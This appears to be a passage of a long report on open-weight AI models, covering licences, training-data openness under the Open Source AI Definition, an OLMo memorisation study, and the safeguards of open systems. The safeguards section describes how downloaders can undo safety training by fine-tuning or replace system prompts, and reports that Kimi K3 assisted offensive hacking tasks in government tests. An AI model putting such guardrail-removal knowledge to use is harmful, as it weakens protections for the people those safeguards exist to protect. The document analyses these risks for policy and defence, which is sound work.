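Of the 96 models RedMonk was tracking by September, 51 per cent were open in some way. In an earlier count of 40 such models, RedMonk found that half had a licence approved by the Open Source Initiative. Permissive licences are somewhat more common among less prominent models. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, sorted the licences of about 605,000 models on Hugging Face and found that 62.8 per cent were permissive and 19 per cent were written specially for machine learning, many with use restrictions.

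### Open weights with restricted use: Kimi K3

Anybody can download and change Kimi K3, and most people can sell what they make with it. Its licence, which Moonshot AI published with the weights, begins much like the MIT licence and then adds two conditions for large businesses.

The stricter one applies to companies that offer "Model as a Service", letting customers send their own requests to the model or fine-tune it. If such a company and its affiliates have taken in more than $20 million over any twelve months, it must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 for any commercial purpose. The limit applies to total revenue, so a cloud company that earns $50 million from storage and nothing yet from AI would still need permission to host K3. Interconnected calls the threshold "comically low" and says almost all cloud platforms that resell models already exceed it.

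The other condition requires products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to prominently display the name "Kimi K3". Neither condition covers internal use. A bank with billions in revenue could run K3 for its own staff without asking anyone, as long as outsiders had no access to the model or its output. A start-up could build K3 into a legal drafting app and sell it freely until it became very large.

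In the framework's terms, K3's weights are a downloadable component with a restrictive licence. That licence would fail the Open Source Initiative's long-standing rules for software licences, which forbid discrimination against groups or fields of activity. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, credits Moonshot with consistently calling the model "open weight" rather than "open source". The licence for its predecessor, K2, which Moonshot called "modified MIT", had only the condition about displaying the name.

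The restrictions may already affect the market. Willison found seven companies offering K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, most of them at the same price as Moonshot. Competitors would normally try to undercut one another when anyone may host a model. The matching prices could reflect agreements with Moonshot or the high cost of running such a large model.

Digital Applied describes Cursor's compliance with even the milder K2 condition as unresolved. It says Cursor reportedly passed $1 billion in annual revenue in November 2025, or more than $80 million a month, which is well above the level at which a product built on Kimi K2.5 must display the model's name. Automated checks can miss such a clause. For example, ScanCode LicenseDB, a database that companies use to identify licences, lists the K2 licence as "Permissive" in its entry *Moonshot AI Modified MIT 2025*.

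### A licence written for models

The OpenMDW (Open Model, Data and Weights) licence is an attempt to fix the mismatch. The Linux Foundation and its partners introduced it in 2025 and published version 1.1 on 28 May 2026. On the same day, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced that NVIDIA would use it for future releases in four model families.

The licence covers whatever a developer chooses to publish under it, whether weights, code, documentation or data. It grants rights under copyright, patent, database and trade secret law. It places no restrictions on the model's output, so a user could train a competing model on it. Dolan says the idea came partly from academics who wanted to follow the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework but struggled to choose a suitable licence for every file. Basdevant and colleagues had recommended different licences for different components, which is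 more precise but requires legal knowledge that a small research group may not have. Arcee AI's *Trinity is moving to OpenMDW-1.1* gives a similar reason for moving all of the company's Trinity models, including the compressed versions, to the new licence.

Under the most disputed part of OpenMDW, anyone who sues claiming that the model infringes a patent or copyright loses the right to use it, unless the other side sued first. Apache 2.0 has a similar rule for patents only. Under OpenMDW, a programmer who believed that NVIDIA had unlawfully trained Nemotron on her code would have to give up Nemotron to sue. Fontana expects some open source developers to think this goes too far, and he sees no compelling reason to choose OpenMDW over Apache 2.0.

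The licence also can't grant rights the developer doesn't have. Third-party software in a release keeps its own licence, as Dolan confirmed when another lawyer raised the example. Users are responsible for checking whether anyone else has a claim to the material. A single licence file is simpler to read than several, but it doesn't prove everything in the package is free to use.

Dolan submitted version 1.1 to the Open Source Initiative for approval on 13 August 2026. By early September the discussion had passed 90 messages, and RedMonk thought objections to the lawsuit clause and the definitions might prevent approval. In a message Dolan quoted in his reply, Fontana argued that the Initiative shouldn't apply a looser standard to OpenMDW as an "AI license", because developers will also use it for ordinary software. Adoption is still small. In August the licence project counted 48 groups of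 releases from 12 publishers, with NVIDIA among the largest users.

### Terms that disappear downstream

Even a well-written licence only helps if people can find and follow it. In a 2025 study, Jewitt and colleagues traced popular models from Hugging Face into about 136,000 software projects on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. They searched the projects for each model's name, then analysed the code to confirm that it loaded the model. In 35.5 per cent of the links between a model and an application, a permissive licence had replaced restrictive terms. Applications kept the category of licence written for machine learning in only 0.4 per cent of cases.

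These figures probably overstate the number of clear legal violations. An application often contains a line of code that downloads the model from Hugging Face rather than the model itself, and the programmer may be entitled to put a permissive licence on the rest of the code. Jewitt and colleagues counted these cases as conflicts because many AI licences require applications to pass on the original terms. Still, somebody who sees only "MIT" on the application has no warning that the model may forbid certain uses. The researchers' software could suggest a compatible licence for 86.4 per cent of the conflicts, so most seem to come from carelessness rather than from terms that can't be reconciled.

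In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) examined 4,077 models labelled with the permissive licences MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD and found that 95.8 per cent lacked the full licence text. Only 3.2 per cent had both the text and a copyright notice, compared with 74.2 per cent of the applications on GitHub. On Hugging Face, a developer can declare a licence with a single line in the model's description, and many apparently do nothing more.

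The researchers argue that a licence label without the licence text leaves users in legal doubt, because the text contains the permission and its conditions. A court might well decide that a developer who wrote "MIT" meant to give permission, so the risk to an ordinary user may be modest. The loss of credit is easier to establish. Even when models came with complete licence paperwork, only 5.75 per cent of the applications using them kept the copyright notice, which is nearly the only thing a permissive licence requires.

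## Training data and documentation

Even developers who publish a model's weights usually withhold its training data. RedMonk's *What the OSS Summit Says About OSS in 2026* (2026), an account of an open source conference in May, describes data as "one of the last holdouts to an open AI landscape". Without the data, outsiders have to infer from a model's behavior what it learned, or trust what its developer has written about it.

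### What outsiders can check with each kind of data

The pre-training dataset is by far the largest, and most of the information in a model comes from it. Public examples include the Pile, C4 and Dolma, which the Allen Institute used for OLMo. Someone who has the dataset can measure how much of it is in Basque, search it for a person's medical details, or look for the source of a sentence that the model keeps repeating. Basdevant and colleagues point to research documenting hate speech and low-quality text in Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that many developers use. But developers filter the archive before training, so a study of Common Crawl gives only a rough idea of what a particular model was trained on.

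Suppose a chatbot responds to every question about a contract by recommending a lawyer. An auditor with the fine-tuning dataset could find out whether the sample answers contained this advice or the behavior came from somewhere else.

Preference data shows which answers the developer rewarded. If the people who compared answers tended to choose the longer or more flattering one, an outsider could see that pattern in their choices. The data may also show which sensitive questions the developer wanted the model to refuse, because some comparisons will be between answering and refusing.

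Outsiders who have the evaluation data can repeat the developer's tests and look for gaps, such as a lack of questions about children in a medical test. If they also have the pre-training data, they can search it for the test questions. A model trained on a question and its answer may score well without being able to solve similar problems. But published questions may end up in the training data of later models.

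Evaluation prompts matter when people compare scores. One developer might tell the model that it is a legal expert before each question, while another gives it only the question. If both publish their prompts, a third party can test the two models in the same way.

A developer that builds on someone else's model can publish only its own data. Cursor, for example, could release everything it used to train Composer, but only Moonshot could release the data behind the base model. Basdevant and colleagues note that many tools inherit undocumented datasets in this way.

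### What documentation adds

The framework lists four kinds of data documentation. A description of the dataset's characteristics covers its languages, topics and formats. Provenance records show where each part came from and how the dataset changed between versions, which is useful when developers repeatedly merge older collections. Annotation guidelines are the instructions the developer gave to the people who labelled or compared examples. Quality checks give the results of tests on the data, such as tests for garbled text.

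Some of this information isn't in the data. A preference dataset might show that workers chose the more cautious answer nine times out of ten, but readers would have to check the workers' guidelines to see whether the developer had told them to. Basdevant and colleagues add that details about the workers and their employers can expose discrimination or labour problems at outsourcing companies.

Model cards cover a model's purpose, design and test results, the uses its developer advises against, and the computing power it needed. Evaluation reports explain in more detail how the developer ran the tests. They may include the results of red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Some developers also publish impact assessments, which describe how a system might affect different groups of people. These are harder to write for an open model because the developer may not know who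 will use it.

Documentation is much quicker to read than a dataset, but its accuracy depends on the developer being careful and honest. If a developer reports in a model card that 5 per cent of the training text is Spanish, only someone with the dataset can check the figure. Basdevant and colleagues found that developers often document their models in little detail and that documentation practices vary between projects.

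### Licences for datasets

Licences for data are even less settled than licences for weights. Basdevant and colleagues give three examples of data licences: the Linux Foundation's CDLA-Permissive, the Open Data Commons Attribution License, and the Public Domain Dedication and License. Research they cite found that more than 70 per cent of the licences for popular datasets on GitHub and Hugging Face were "unspecified". Where a sharing site did show a licence, it often differed from the one the original author had chosen.

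Even a clear licence leaves some uncertainty, because the person who compiled the dataset can license only their own rights. Somebody who publishes a collection of a million news articles under an attribution licence hasn't obtained the newspapers' permission by doing so. Other people can therefore still have claims on most of the contents of a dataset that is free to download and openly licensed.

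RedMonk also found no consensus on data licences or on who should judge them. In *Welcome diverse approaches to training data*, a discussion on the Open Source Initiative's forum, one participant observed that none of the Initiative's approved licences dealt with data. The participant wanted the Initiative to work with Creative Commons, which publishes widely used licences for text and images. Another participant, a member of the Creative Commons board, pointed to the Open Definition, a standard for open content and data, but said it was dormant.

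The Open Source Initiative could approve OpenMDW, which explicitly covers data. That would give developers an approved licence for data, but it wouldn't settle which datasets count as open. The Initiative's *Open Data and Open Source AI* describes data governance as "an unresolved issue". The Initiative held a workshop on the subject with 20 experts on 10 and 11 October 2024, weeks before it published its definition of Open Source AI.

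### Is the training data the source code?

Basdevant and colleagues could leave open whether training data counts as source code, but the Open Source Initiative had to take a position when it wrote the Open Source AI Definition (OSAID), which its board approved in October 2024. The Initiative asked what people would need in order to modify an AI system. In Richard Gall's article about the definition's critics, *The Open Source AI Definition* (2024), the Initiative's chair, Tracy Hinds, tells Gall that they would need the weights, the training code, the data-processing code, and the data itself, "unless it's illegal to distribute".

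On Hinds's account, the data is part of the source, and the dispute is mainly about the exception. Software has no such exception, so a program isn't open source if part of its source code is unpublished, even if the developer has no right to publish it.

Under the OSAID, a developer who can't share the data may provide "data information" instead. According to the open source conference All Things Open, this information must be detailed enough for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent system". It must list all the publicly available training data and, separately, the data that people can get from third parties. In the framework's terms, the Initiative accepts documentation, an attribute, in place of a dataset, a component.

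#### The case for data information

The Open Source Initiative's arguments are mostly legal and appear in its *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025), a summary of talks by Stefano Maffulli, then the Initiative's director, and Jordan Maris, its EU policy analyst. European copyright law allows developers to train on copyrighted works in some circumstances, but not to redistribute them, so a developer could train a model legally but break the law by publishing its dataset. Copyright also differs between countries, so a dataset that is legal to share in one may be illegal to share in another. Italy, for example, claims rights over images of Michelangelo's *David*.

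Very large datasets almost inevitably include some copyrighted works by accident. If the OSAID required developers to publish all their data, the discovery of one such work could force a developer to withdraw the dataset, and the model would then lose its open source status. The Initiative thinks this would be unreasonable.

Privacy is another reason not to require that all training data be public. Patients may agree to let a hospital train a diagnostic model on their scans without agreeing to put the scans online. In Mozilla's report on open source AI, Krikorian describes a similar case, a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori. It uses a licence under which the recordings stay with the communities that provided them. Such a requirement would exclude projects like these from Open Source AI, even if they released everything else.

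Requiring developers to publish training data could also leave open models with less to learn from. Open Future (2025), a think tank that worked with the Initiative on a paper about data governance, describes data as both abundant and scarce. Most generative models are built on data from the open web, but developers with access to restricted data have an advantage. All Things Open argues that compulsory publication would permanently limit Open Source AI to smaller datasets.

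The legal arguments are strong reasons not to force publication. The privacy argument is weaker when the developer also publishes the weights, because language models memorise some of their training data. Basdevant and colleagues warn that releasing weights doesn't necessarily protect privacy better than releasing the data. A hospital that keeps its records secret but publishes a model trained on them might still reveal some patients' information.

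#### The case against

Some critics think a model without its data shouldn't have the label at all. Julien Sobrier of the software security company Endor Labs told Gall that developers must open "the whole chain", including the training set, before anyone calls a model open. The harshest critic has been Sam Johnston, who works on AI at the non-profit Kwaai. He transcribed all 18 of the Initiative's public meetings on the definition, and he accuses the organisation in *The Missing Third Leg* of excluding training data by design.

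Critics who consider a description of the training data insufficient appeal to two of the four freedoms, to study a model and to modify it. A researcher can learn from a description that the data included a particular collection of web pages, but not which of those pages led the model to learn a false claim. She also can't easily recreate the collection from a list of addresses, because web pages change and disappear. The standard of a "substantially equivalent system" is also hard to test, because the only conclusive test for a large model would be to build such a system, at enormous cost.

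The Initiative says data information helps later developers check a model for bias, copyright problems and data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in the training data. This is plausible for copyright, where a good list of sources reveals a lot, but much less plausible for poisoning. An attacker might hide a few hundred harmful pages among billions, and no summary of the dataset would reveal them unless the developer had already found them.

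The critics' argument about studying models is stronger than their argument about rebuilding them. Rebuilding a model also requires the training code and more money than most organisations have, while searching the training data costs far less and is within reach of many university groups.

Hinds told Gall that some people want more components for transparency, while others think the weights and architecture are enough. She considers both views legitimate but thinks neither is the best way to encourage collaboration. She cares most that developers can "fork" a system, meaning take it and develop their own version.

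Amanda Brock, who leads the industry group OpenUK but was speaking for herself, rejects a single definition for AI. She argues that data and software are different kinds of intellectual property and that it would be better to define the individual components. Matt Barker of the security company Venafi also found it confusing to combine training data with open source software, because lawyers have usually advised people to license the two separately. Brock's proposal is close to what Basdevant and colleagues did. It allows people to call a model's weights open and its data closed without deciding whether a hospital's model should have the same label as OLMo.

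That decision can't be avoided if the label has consequences, for example in law. The disagreement is then about whether a model should be able to qualify when its developer has shared everything the law allows. The Initiative thinks it should, because otherwise developers in whole fields such as medicine would have little reason to try to qualify. Sobrier's standard depends on what users receive, and it makes no difference to them whether the developer withheld the data out of secrecy or because of a privacy law.

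#### How strict is the exception?

The Open Source Initiative hasn't described its own rule consistently. Hinds's wording in 2024 allowed developers to withhold data only if distributing it was illegal. In a slide from its *2025 affiliates town hall* (2025), the Initiative similarly asked for a complete list of the data and "the actual training dataset", with the note "when legally possible". But in September 2026, Katie Steen-James wrote in the Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) that developers of Open Source AI release either the data or a detailed account of how they built it.

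The difference matters for a company that could lawfully publish its dataset but would rather not help its competitors. Under the 2024 and 2025 wording, the company would have to publish the data to qualify, while under Steen-James's wording it could publish a description instead. She was writing for a general audience and may have shortened the rule, but a company could cite her version in good faith.

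### The OLMo experiment

Steen-James describes a study that used OLMo's full training dataset and checkpoints as an example of what researchers can do with Open Source AI. The researchers added new information to the training data and observed how the model memorised and forgot it. She doesn't name the study, but her description matches an experiment in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2024).

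The researchers wanted to know what happens inside a model each time it reads a fact. They took saved versions of two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, from early, middle and late in pre-training. By then the models had read about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens, the short pieces into which a program splits text. The researchers resumed training on the original data but replaced a small part of it with passages GPT-4 had written about things that don't exist, such as the fortieth government of Mars. Because the facts were invented, the models couldn't have learned them earlier.

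The researchers compared three ways of presenting a passage. In one, the model read the same text ten times, with 100 training steps between readings. In another, it read a new paraphrase each time. In the third, it read the passage only once. Ordinary training then continued.

To measure learning, they wrote 1,800 fill-in-the-blank tests, 15 for each passage. Of each 15, five repeated a sentence from the passage, five reworded it, and five required the model to combine facts from several sentences. After each training step, they recorded the log probability the model gave the correct words, which shows small gains long before the model would get the answer right.

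They also calculated how much of a gain survived. Let L₀ be the log probability before the model first read the passage, L₁ the peak shortly after the last reading, and L(t) the value t steps after that peak. The share retained is

R(t) = (L(t) − L₀) / (L₁ − L₀).

If the value rises from −6 to −4 and then falls to −5.5, the model has kept 0.5 of a gain of 2, or 25 per cent. When R(t) reaches zero, the gain has disappeared.

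Chang and colleagues found that the probability of the correct words jumped after each reading and then began to fall. The model learned a fact by accumulating these small gains faster than it lost them. The gains were largest for exact sentences and smallest for tests that combined facts. Repeating identical text produced larger gains than paraphrasing, but the model also lost them faster, so the results of the two methods were similar after 2,000 steps.

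The larger model gained more from each reading than the smaller one. Surprisingly, versions from late in training gained no more than earlier ones, so reading more text hadn't made the models better at picking up new facts. Forgetting followed a power law, so it was rapid at first and then slowed. Models forgot less quickly when they processed more text in each training step.

These results may explain why language models do badly on obscure facts. If a fact appears so rarely that the gain from one reading has vanished before the next, the model may never learn it. The results also suggest why removing duplicates from training data helps. The experiment used fairly small models from a single family and facts written by another model, so the exact rates may not apply to the largest systems. The basic pattern is more convincing because it was the same at every stage of the 7-billion-weight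 model's training.

Chang and colleagues say they chose OLMo because its developers had published the checkpoints, the exact sequence of training data and the optimiser states. An optimiser state is the training program's record of its recent adjustments, and it lets someone resume training as if it had never stopped. With only a description of the data, the researchers would have had to assemble a similar dataset, and they couldn't have been sure whether the model was forgetting what it had learned about the Martian government or responding to a change in its training data.

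Steen-James writes that the study was "only possible because Olmo is released as Open Source AI". This gives the definition too much credit, because a model can qualify through data information alone, and the experiment would have been much weaker on such a model. OLMo's developers went beyond that minimum. EleutherAI's memorisation study of Pythia also depended on knowing the exact order of the data. Both studies therefore support the critics' demand for the data itself more than they support the Initiative's compromise.

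### Which sixteen models?

The September 2026 edition of Mozilla's report states that of sixteen notable open releases, "None ships the data recipe the OSI definition asks for." That claim is hard to reconcile with complete releases like OLMo. Steen-James, writing for the Open Source Initiative (OSI) the same month, treats OLMo as Open Source AI.

Mozilla also appears to have confused two definitions. Beside the claim, it lists "The OSI definition, ten points", which include free redistribution, source code and no discrimination against fields of endeavour. Those points come from the Initiative's much older definition of open source software and don't mention training data, so a model couldn't fail them for lacking a data recipe. The requirement for data information comes from the OSAID. The confusion is understandable. A participant in *Training data access*, another discussion on the Initiative's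 forum, pointed out that the Initiative was leaving the software definition untouched and that several people had asked how the two were connected.

The text accompanying Mozilla's chart doesn't list the sixteen models, explain how Mozilla chose them or define a data recipe. It gives the source only as "Mozilla analysis, Aug 2026". If the test was the OSAID's requirement for data information, neither OLMo nor the Swiss national model that Krikorian praises in the same report can have been among the sixteen, because both would have passed. Mozilla could have applied a stricter test than the Initiative's, but it's hard to think of one that a model with a fully public dataset would fail.

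The most likely explanation is that "notable" meant popular or highly capable, and that Mozilla's sixteen were mostly commercial models. The finding is believable for that group. RedMonk's May survey also found no Open Source AI, although missing code may be part of the reason. Mozilla's claim would be false if it covered all open releases. Counterexamples include OLMo, the Swiss model, EleutherAI's Pythia, and LLM360, which Basdevant and colleagues describe and which set out to disclose its exact pre-training data and every saved checkpoint. LLM360's founders argued that partial releases force other teams to rediscover details that are already known.

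In 2025 the Open Source Initiative noted that IBM and DeepSeek were releasing more of the training code for their Granite and R1 models. It also counted the Common Pile, published by EleutherAI, among the "truly open" training datasets.

### Discussions about changing the definition

The Open Source Initiative has begun consulting on the OSAID's future. Its *Open Source AI Salons* (2026) announced small meetings in Raleigh, North Carolina, on 21 October and in Barcelona on 27 October, for people from universities, companies, governments and civil society. On 10 November the Initiative published a post on the first salons, headed "Shaping the OSAID, Together". The salons are for discussion rather than voting, and version 1.0 was still the definition on the Initiative's website that day.

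Participants meet under the Chatham House Rule, which lets them repeat what they hear but not reveal who said it. This may help a company's lawyer speak frankly about why the company won't publish its data. The rule also makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether an argument for keeping data information comes from a hospital or from a company that wants to protect its dataset.

Any change would involve a trade-off that Hinds and Brock argued about in 2024. Hinds described version 1.0 as "a workable standard" that the Initiative would improve as people learned more about reproducing AI systems. Brock replied that lawmakers are unlikely to adopt a definition that keeps changing. Requiring the data in every case would satisfy Sobrier but reopen the problem of medical and copyrighted material. A smaller revision could state plainly that developers must publish any data they can lawfully share.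 This would match Hinds's account of the rule and stop companies from using data information merely to keep a dataset secret.

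## Safeguards and the safety of open systems

The last of the framework's four tenets is that nobody can judge an AI system's safety from the model alone. Basdevant and colleagues therefore treat safety measures as an attribute of the whole system. The tenet also appears in both summaries of the 2026 article.

### Why context matters

*AI safety is not a model property*, a March 2024 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, one of the framework's signatories, argues that a model receives the text of a request but usually has little information about the person making it. Suppose someone asks for a short email telling employees to confirm their bank details by Friday. A payroll department might need this message, and so might a fraudster. Training the model to refuse the fraudster would also make it refuse the payroll department. The email provider can judge better because it can see whether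 a new account has just sent the message to 10,000 strangers.

Computer security has the same problem. An engineer looking for flaws in her own company's software may ask a model exactly what an intruder would ask.

The argument is weaker for some kinds of content. No context makes a request for child sexual abuse material legitimate, so developers have good reason to make the model itself unable to produce it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes work on removing such abilities from models, such as "nudification", which turns photographs of real people into nude images. Basdevant and colleagues make a similar concession in a footnote, describing fake intimate images as inherently risky.

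Supporters of the framework differ in how much weight they give the system around the model. In his post for Mozilla, Surman writes that it matters "just as much" as the model. In the proceedings of the second Columbia Convening, François and colleagues call safety a property of the system as much as of the model, "if not more". But they add that the safety of the base model "remains crucial", and they advise developers to check safety test results before choosing a base model.

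### What still works after a download

Staged and gated release affect who gets the model and when. The framework's other safeguards are guardrails, which are technical limits on what a model does, and policies for users. The table shows what happens to both when an outside user runs the weights on their own machine.

| Safeguard | What it does | On a stranger's machine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Usage policy | Sets out forbidden uses | May still bind the user legally, but the developer can't see violations |
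| Reporting channels | Let people report misuse and seek redress | Still collect reports, but the developer can't correct or withdraw the copy |
| Safety-trained weights | Make the model refuse some requests | Come with the download, but the user can undo the training |
| Programmable filters | Apply handwritten rules to what goes in or comes out | Work only if the user installs them |
| Separate safeguard models | Check inputs or outputs against a policy | Work only if the user installs them |
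| System prompts | Add the developer's instructions to each request | The user can replace them |

Only the safety training is part of the weights file. Everything else depends on the user's cooperation or on somebody noticing the harm afterwards.

Many users cooperate with safeguards. A hospital that builds a chatbot on an open model wants it to behave safely, and with open filters it can read the rules, test them and adapt them to its patients. Closed filtering services are harder to check. François and colleagues point out that some don't reveal the probability behind each decision, which developers need to calculate standard measures of accuracy.

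The disadvantage is that developers who use open models have to find, test and connect their own filters, while most closed models that companies offer through an API come with some. François and colleagues report that the available tools often duplicate one another or don't work together, which adds to the work. Some developers will presumably skip adding filters.

The size of a model also affects who chooses its safeguards. Few people own a machine that can run Kimi K3, so most will use it through a hosting company, which can add filters and close accounts. The framework lists hosted access as a type of release, since a developer can offer it alongside the weights. A host's safeguards protect people only while the alternatives to hosted access are inconvenient. Smaller models run on ordinary computers, and a criminal group with money can rent computers that can run larger ones.

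### The user chooses the system

If safety depends on the surrounding system, whoever downloads the weights decides how safe that system will be. Critics of open release can therefore accept all of Basdevant and colleagues' points about context and still draw the opposite conclusion. A company that keeps its model closed controls both the model and the surrounding system. It gives up control of that system if it publishes the weights, which it can't take back.

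Basdevant and colleagues acknowledge that anyone with a model's weights can remove its guardrails, but they don't solve this problem. In an appendix of disputed questions, they ask how to deal with the resulting risks. They also report that some scholars consider the trade-offs unacceptable for the most advanced models and think developers shouldn't release those models openly.

Safety training offers only limited protection. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, calls the freedom to modify a model the "defining challenge" for open-weight safety. It found that a modest amount of further training could consistently undo existing protections, probably because safety training mostly teaches a model not to use a capability without removing it. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*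 (2026) similarly describes a capability as extremely hard to remove once the base model has it.

Sometimes a model will help with hacking without anyone having to remove its safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Kimi K3's hacking skills in 2026. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the model helped with offensive tasks "without pushback".

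K3 was much less capable than the best closed models. It scored 32 per cent on one part of the testing, against 24 per cent for Z.ai's GLM-5.2, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. K3 did not fully succeed on any of 41 especially hard tasks involving the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, while the strongest comparison models fully succeeded on an average of 20.

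However, the institutes had switched off the American closed models' system-level safeguards for the comparison, and the public versions have them on. That was a sensible way to compare abilities, but a criminal would normally have to choose between a stronger closed model with filters and a weaker model without them. For some attacks, the weaker model could be more useful. The tests therefore support the framework's claim that the surrounding system matters, and they also show why critics worry about letting users build that system.

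### How much risk a release adds

One reply is that critics should measure the marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds beyond what closed models and existing tools already allow. If a search engine gives a criminal the same instructions, withholding a model achieves little. Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and others proposed a six-step way to work this out in February 2024, and Basdevant and colleagues summarise it:

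1. Specify the threat, including who might attack whom and how.
2. Work out how great the risk would be without open models.
3. Identify the defences that already exist against it.
4. Present evidence of the risk that releasing the weights would add.
5. Assess how hard it would be to defend against that extra risk.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

The method can be applied to a recent rise in cyberattacks. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. The following account of the NCSC's blog post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, comes from *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026).

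The threat is an intruder who connects a model to automated hacking software and lets it search many organisations for weak points. Without AI, the intruder could do this by hand, but more slowly. The NCSC found that none of the weaknesses were new and that the tools gave attackers "no new capability". Standard security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen.

The added risk comes from speed, scale, persistence and low cost. The NCSC attributed this largely to the wide availability of the hacking software, combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell unauthorised access to closed models. The agency gave no breakdown between open models and resellers, so it isn't possible to say how many of the attacks would have happened if no developer had released its weights.

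The NCSC's evidence on how hard the attacks are to defend against is mixed. They are noisy and so fairly easy to detect, but the agency warned that future software might be stealthier. David Chismon, its chief technology officer for architecture, had recently said that AI would probably help attackers more than defenders in the short term because autonomous defences weren't yet reliable. Preventable attacks can also still succeed, because many organisations neglect basic security. One of the programs the NCSC discussed was reportedly behind an attack on the European Commission in October.

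Open models probably add some risk here, mainly by letting people carry out more of the attacks they already knew how to do. Better security would reduce the danger whichever model an attacker used. Restricting new open models would reduce it less, because older models and resellers would still be available.

However, the method's choice of baseline is a weakness. If each developer compares its new model with the best open model available, every release can seem to make little difference, even if the releases together make a large one. A fixed baseline, such as the situation before any capable open models existed, would show the total difference but would be little help in judging whether one more release matters.

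Kapoor and his colleagues examined earlier work on the risks of open models and in many cases found the evidence lacking. That was a fair criticism in early 2024, but missing evidence doesn't show that a risk is small. Open models have also become much more capable since then. The Singapore document gives priority to "uplift studies", which measure how much a model increases a would-be attacker's abilities. Such studies would supply evidence for the fourth step, where it is often hardest to find.

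### Defences outside the model

Some defences work regardless of how an attacker got help. A person who wants to build a biological weapon may need to order DNA, and the company that makes it can screen the order. The Singapore document lists this screening among its priorities. Similarly, a social media company can check uploaded images for abuse, whether they came from an open model, a closed one or a camera. In a 2023 policy brief summarised by Basdevant and colleagues, Bommasani and colleagues encouraged governments to look for such "choke points" further downstream.

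François and colleagues find a precedent in computer security, where people have argued for decades about publishing tools that both attackers and defenders can use. They quote officials at CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, who described a general consensus that open source security tools help defenders more than adversaries. The recent attacks complicate this comparison, because developers originally designed the hacking software in the NCSC's account for red teaming, in which organisations test their own defences. Such tools may still do more good than harm, but the balance can shift when a cheap model can run them all night.

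Defences outside the model also vary between threats. DNA synthesis companies are few enough to supervise, at least in principle, but every organisation with a computer network has to maintain its own security. The case for limiting what the model can do is stronger when defence depends on many separate organisations.

### Safeguards in the training data

Another approach is for developers to remove the most dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it and later users have no hidden ability to uncover. This safeguard remains in place when the weights are shared. The framework has no separate entry for it, although Basdevant and colleagues mention that moderation can start with the training data.

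O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested the idea by training several language models, each with 6.9 billion weights, from scratch. They trained some on ordinary data and others on data without text related to biological threats. To avoid working with dangerous information, they measured the effect with a multiple-choice test that experts had written as a harmless stand-in.

The filtered models did much worse on this test but just as well on unrelated tasks. Filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computing needed for training. The filtered models resisted attempts to teach them the missing knowledge for up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training.

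However, a filtered model can still use dangerous information it is given. If a product gives the model a search tool, the tool may supply what the developer removed, so even a safeguard built into the weights depends partly on the system around them. O'Brien and colleagues found that a different safeguard, applied after training, helped with this weakness, but none of the defences they tested could withstand a combination of attacks. They recommend several layers of defence.

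Filtering may work better as models grow. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), Rathi and Radford (2026) found that filtering reduced unwanted knowledge more in larger language models, testing models with up to 1.8 billion weights. Another team saw the same trend in models with up to 5 billion. It is unclear whether the trend continues up to the size of Kimi K3, which has 560 times as many weights as the largest of these models, or whether it holds for models of proteins and genomes, whose developers already rely on filtering.

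How well filtering works also depends on the subject. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes filtering as more effective for broad areas of knowledge than for narrow kinds of behaviour. A developer can remove much of the specialised literature on dangerous viruses and still have a good general assistant. Hacking is harder to filter out because it draws on the same understanding of software as ordinary programming. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists this overlap between attack and defence as an unanswered question about filtering.

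#### The Kimi K3.1 Pro result

Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, in October 2026. The company filtered cyberattack material out of the model's training data before the open release. InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian article based on a Reuters report, adds that Moonshot also removed such material from the exercises used in reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and a program rewards success.

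Moonshot then compared the result with a version trained without these cuts. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the unfiltered version solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks in the company's test of exploiting real software flaws, while the released version solved 81 per cent. The older K3 had solved 33.3 per cent.

Filtering doubled the share of tasks that K3.1 Pro failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. The model still gained 47.7 percentage points on its predecessor, compared with the 57.2 it would have gained without filtering, so filtering prevented only about a sixth of the increase. The released model is far better at hacking than K3, which had already helped with attacks in the government tests.

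K3.1 Pro's programming ability probably explains much of this. It scored 65.7 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4 per cent. Moonshot wanted to keep those general skills, and a model this good at programming can work out many software weaknesses on its own.

Moonshot's cuts also differ from the experiment in *Deep Ignorance*, in which O'Brien and colleagues filtered the data from the beginning. Moonshot built K3.1 Pro by training K3 much further, so whatever K3 had already learned about attacks was presumably still there. The scores don't show how easily somebody could restore the missing skills, and K3.1 Pro may not resist modification as well as the small biology models did.

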